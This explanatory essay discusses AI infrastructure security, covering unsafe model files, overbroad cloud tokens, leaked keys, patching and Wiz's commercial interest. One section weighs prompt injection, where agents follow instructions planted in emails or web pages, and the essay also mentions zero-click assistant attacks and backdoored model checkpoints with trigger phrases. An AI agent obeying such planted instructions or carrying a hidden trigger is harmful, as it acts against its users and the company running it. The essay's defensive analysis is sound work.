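Ben-Sasson bases his advice to adopters on the principle that AI security is "first and foremost infrastructure security", which he stated at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 while discussing NVIDIA's container toolkit. SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) reported Wiz's finding that a flaw in the toolkit could have exposed data and models in 37% of cloud environments. A year earlier, Luttwak had made the weaker claim to TechTarget that AI security is "also infrastructure security".

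On their closing slide, Ben-Sasson and Riancho list training frameworks such as PyTorch, graphics processor drivers, inference servers and vector databases. An inference server loads the trained model and answers requests. A vector database stores documents as lists of numbers so an application can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. These are all ordinary software, with ordinary bugs. In 2025, for example, Wiz found flaws in NVIDIA's inference server, Triton, which Dataconomy says Microsoft, Amazon and American Express use.

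A company that tests only its model's answers would miss such flaws. Luttwak told TechTarget that AI teams use dozens or even hundreds of tools that their security colleagues don't know, and that the tools' makers did not build them with security in mind.

### Recommendations

Most of the detailed advice comes from the 2023 post on Microsoft's exposed data, so the credit is shared by all five people who signed it. Ben-Sasson's later talks and Luttwak's interviews add to it.

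The five want an organisation's security team to "review and sanitize" any model taken from outside, because loading the file could run an attacker's code. They don't explain how to do this. Hugging Face is more specific, advising users to choose contributors they trust, check the digital signatures on changes, and test models on virtual machines away from production systems. Luttwak extends the checks to the open-source tools used in AI work. In the Hugging Face post, which Ben-Sasson co-signed, Wiz adds that organisations must sandbox any models they let their users run.

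Anything an organisation shares with outsiders should have its own storage account. A link that grants too much access then exposes only data that outsiders were meant to see. Wiz notes that this step alone could have limited the exposure in the Microsoft case.

The advice about Azure amounts to making the links themselves narrow, short-lived and easy to cancel. The type of token Microsoft's researchers used can last indefinitely, and an administrator can cancel one only by replacing the account's master key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. The five signers recommend two alternatives. One follows a policy stored on Azure's servers, which an administrator can revoke centrally. The other carries the identity of the person who created it and expires within seven days. Administrators can also stop staff from reading the master key, which prevents them from creating the long-lived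 kind.

The same post recommends scanning public code, websites and mobile apps for leaked secrets. Such leaks are common even among specialists. According to Wiz's *AI Cyberattacks*, 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list had leaked AI-related secrets on GitHub.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise organisations to keep "critical dependencies up-to-date". Few companies can update everything at once, so the order matters. For the first NVIDIA flaw, Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* suggests starting with machines that run container images from untrusted sources, because an attacker needed control of an image to exploit the flaw.

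Finally, the five signers want security staff to see what AI researchers are doing and to set clear rules for sharing data sets. Posting their link was routine for Microsoft's researchers, but a security team that knew about the project would at least have known to ask how they were releasing the models.

### A worked example

Suppose the farm-software company wants an assistant that answers farmers' questions. It downloads a language model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on years of customer records, and runs the result on a hosted service.

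His advice is most useful when a company downloads a model. An engineer picks a version in the Safetensors format, checks whether the model also needs Python files from its publisher, and first loads everything on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer records for hidden code to steal. The company should also keep the copy it checked, because somebody could later change the file at its source. But these checks would not reveal that someone had trained the model to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular phrase. Red Hat warns that third-party checkpoints can contain such backdoors and recommends tests that look for triggers. These tests cannot rule out a backdoor, because testers cannot try every possible trigger.

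The company stores the customer records for fine-tuning in a private storage account. A data scientist also wants to send sample questions to the university, so these go into a separate account, behind a read-only link that expires in a week. If the data scientist sets the link's permissions too broadly, outsiders still can't reach the records. Using separate accounts prevents a repeat of Microsoft's accident, but the fine-tuned model may have memorised some of the records and could reveal one farmer's address to another, which storage permissions can't prevent. Red Hat recommends testing for memorisation, and the company could also remove names and addresses from the records before training.

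The hosted service needs a key to the company's storage, and the company should issue one that can read only a single folder. In the SAP research, Wiz found its own test account's keys in plain text, so an intruder at the provider may well get this key too. The intruder could then read only that folder, instead of everything the company keeps in the cloud.

Attackers used this kind of access in October 2026. According to *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), the attackers took credentials from a cloud account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, and used them to enter the clouds of customers who had set up their systems to trust that account. They read stored data, collected secrets and tested further credentials they found there. How far such an intruder gets depends first on what each customer has allowed the trusted account to do.

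Giving keys a short lifetime does little to prevent their use immediately after a theft, but it can prevent later abuse. In two cases that Read and McCarthy traced to that month's break-ins at AI developer platforms, the thieves tested the stolen keys within thirty minutes of the theft, too soon for any practical expiry date to have stopped them. In one of the cases, they waited four days before they began the roughly 800,000 requests, so a key that expired after a day would no longer have worked.

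The farm company cannot separate itself from the provider's other customers or update the provider's software. If the provider's barriers fail, an intruder may still get the model and the farmers' questions. Wiz's researchers told TechTarget that organisations should allow for this by adapting their threat models, which are their working lists of what could go wrong. The company might keep its most sensitive records off the service, or choose a provider that gives each customer its own virtual machine.

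### Prompt injection and the RSAC 2026 talk

Even if the farm company does all this, a stranger could still email it instructions for the assistant. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the email as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

Before the RSAC conference in March 2026, Ben-Sasson and Segev were reported as advising security staff to worry less about prompt injection and more about infrastructure. Dark Reading's *Lessons From AI Hacking* (2026) attributes the advice to both men in its subheading, but to Segev in the article itself. The closest statement under Ben-Sasson's name is in Wiz's July 2025 post on the second NVIDIA flaw, which he co-signed. According to the post, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the hype is about "futuristic,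 AI-based attacks", while "old-school" infrastructure flaws "remain the immediate threat". Ben-Sasson evidently agrees that infrastructure comes first, but the direct comparison with prompt injection is Segev's.

The threat model behind the talk covers five layers of the AI stack, from training to deployment. Positive Technologies' *RSAC 2026 video recordings are already online!* (2026) picks out three kinds of failure from the recording: data leaks through badly configured cloud tokens, tampering with the queues that carry requests, and pickle files that run code. These correspond closely to the team's findings at Microsoft, Replicate and Hugging Face. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's slides from 2025 used four groups instead:

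- services for end users, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which exposed users' chats
- data sharing, as in the Microsoft case
- servers and libraries, including Triton and the NVIDIA toolkit
- AI cloud providers, namely Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

None of the findings on the slides is a prompt injection. According to Dark Reading, the researchers compromised almost every major AI platform they targeted, which is strong evidence that infrastructure flaws are common. That doesn't show these flaws matter more than prompt injection, because the team looked only for infrastructure flaws.

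Some people outside Wiz agree with the ranking. A session description in SANS's *SEC536* says the most critical vulnerabilities are in the "underlying architecture" and that the security community is too focused on prompt injection. But its first example is a container with too few resources, which is as much a reliability problem as a security one. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the narrower point that filters on prompts and answers address only a fraction of the risks.

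The argument against putting infrastructure first is that agents, which are models that can use tools to act on their own, can do more harm when they follow planted instructions. If the farm company's assistant only answers questions, a planted instruction produces a bad answer, but if it can also read email and issue refunds, the instruction could send money to a thief. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes how an agent can pick up hidden instructions from a web page or an email without its user doing anything risky. At the same Black Hat conference where Ben-Sasson gave his ranking, the researcher Michael Bargury presented attacks on companies' AI assistants that needed no click from the victim. *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), on Bargury's blog mbgsec, argues that things had become worse in a year because agents can act. Also at the conference, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US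 standards agency, described the security company Coalfire's tests of AI agents with hostile prompts. "There was a success rate of 100%," Vassilev said, although SiliconANGLE does not report how many agents that covered.

In *7 Serious AI Security Risks and How to Mitigate Them*, Wiz warns that indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in outside content, can lead a model to gather sensitive data or run harmful code.

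The recent evidence of real harm favours Segev. Bargury's and Coalfire's demonstrations were researchers' tests, whereas thieves carried out the October 2026 break-ins. Three of the companies they attacked saw signs of a "swarm" of AI agents, according to Read and McCarthy, so better AI is also making attacks on infrastructure faster. But a successful prompt injection may look like an agent doing its job, so victims may not notice or report it.

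The two kinds of attack are also becoming harder to separate. In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported that attackers were trying to exploit LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. They targeted its feature for testing guardrails, the checks on what goes into and comes out of a model, so they could run code on the server with full administrator rights.

Vassilev advised giving agents access only to "assets and data you are willing to live without", which is very close to Ben-Sasson's advice on secrets. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a planted instruction as well as from a stolen key. They can't prevent misuse of a permission that the agent needs for its work, such as issuing refunds, so the farm company would also need a person to approve large payments. "Worry less about prompt injection" is therefore sensible advice for a company whose model only answers questions, but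 poor advice if the company's agent reads strangers' messages and can spend money.

### Wiz's commercial interest

Wiz makes money from the security work its researchers tell organisations to prioritise. In its Microsoft post, Wiz advises readers to use a CSPM, a tool that checks cloud settings for mistakes, which Wiz also sells. Wiz's *AI Security* says most real risk is "in the plumbing", then describes how Wiz can help. Hugging Face, a Wiz customer, uses Wiz's tools to check its cloud settings and find vulnerabilities.

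Wiz's competitors also have a commercial interest. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for models themselves, argues that focusing on a single layer leaves gaps. Wiz has also entered that market. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026) covered its new product in November, and Wiz now offers protection "across every cloud and AI layer". Wiz would therefore also profit from customers' fears about prompt injection, so commercial bias is a less convincing explanation for the ranking.

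Adopters can follow nearly all of the advice without Wiz's products. Safetensors is free, as are the model-file scanners PickleScan and ModelScan. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service that Google also owns, announced that it was adding support for both scanners. Cloud customers can set up a separate storage account, a token that expires in a week and a key that opens one folder themselves. Software updates mostly require staff time.

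The exception is the Hugging Face post's call for "visibility and governance of the entire AI stack", which nearly describes what Wiz sells. A small company can list its models, tools and keys in a spreadsheet. A large one with thousands of cloud accounts probably does need software to find them all, though not necessarily from Wiz. It also needs someone to act on what the software finds. Microsoft's own scanner detected the exposed link, but the company failed to act on it.
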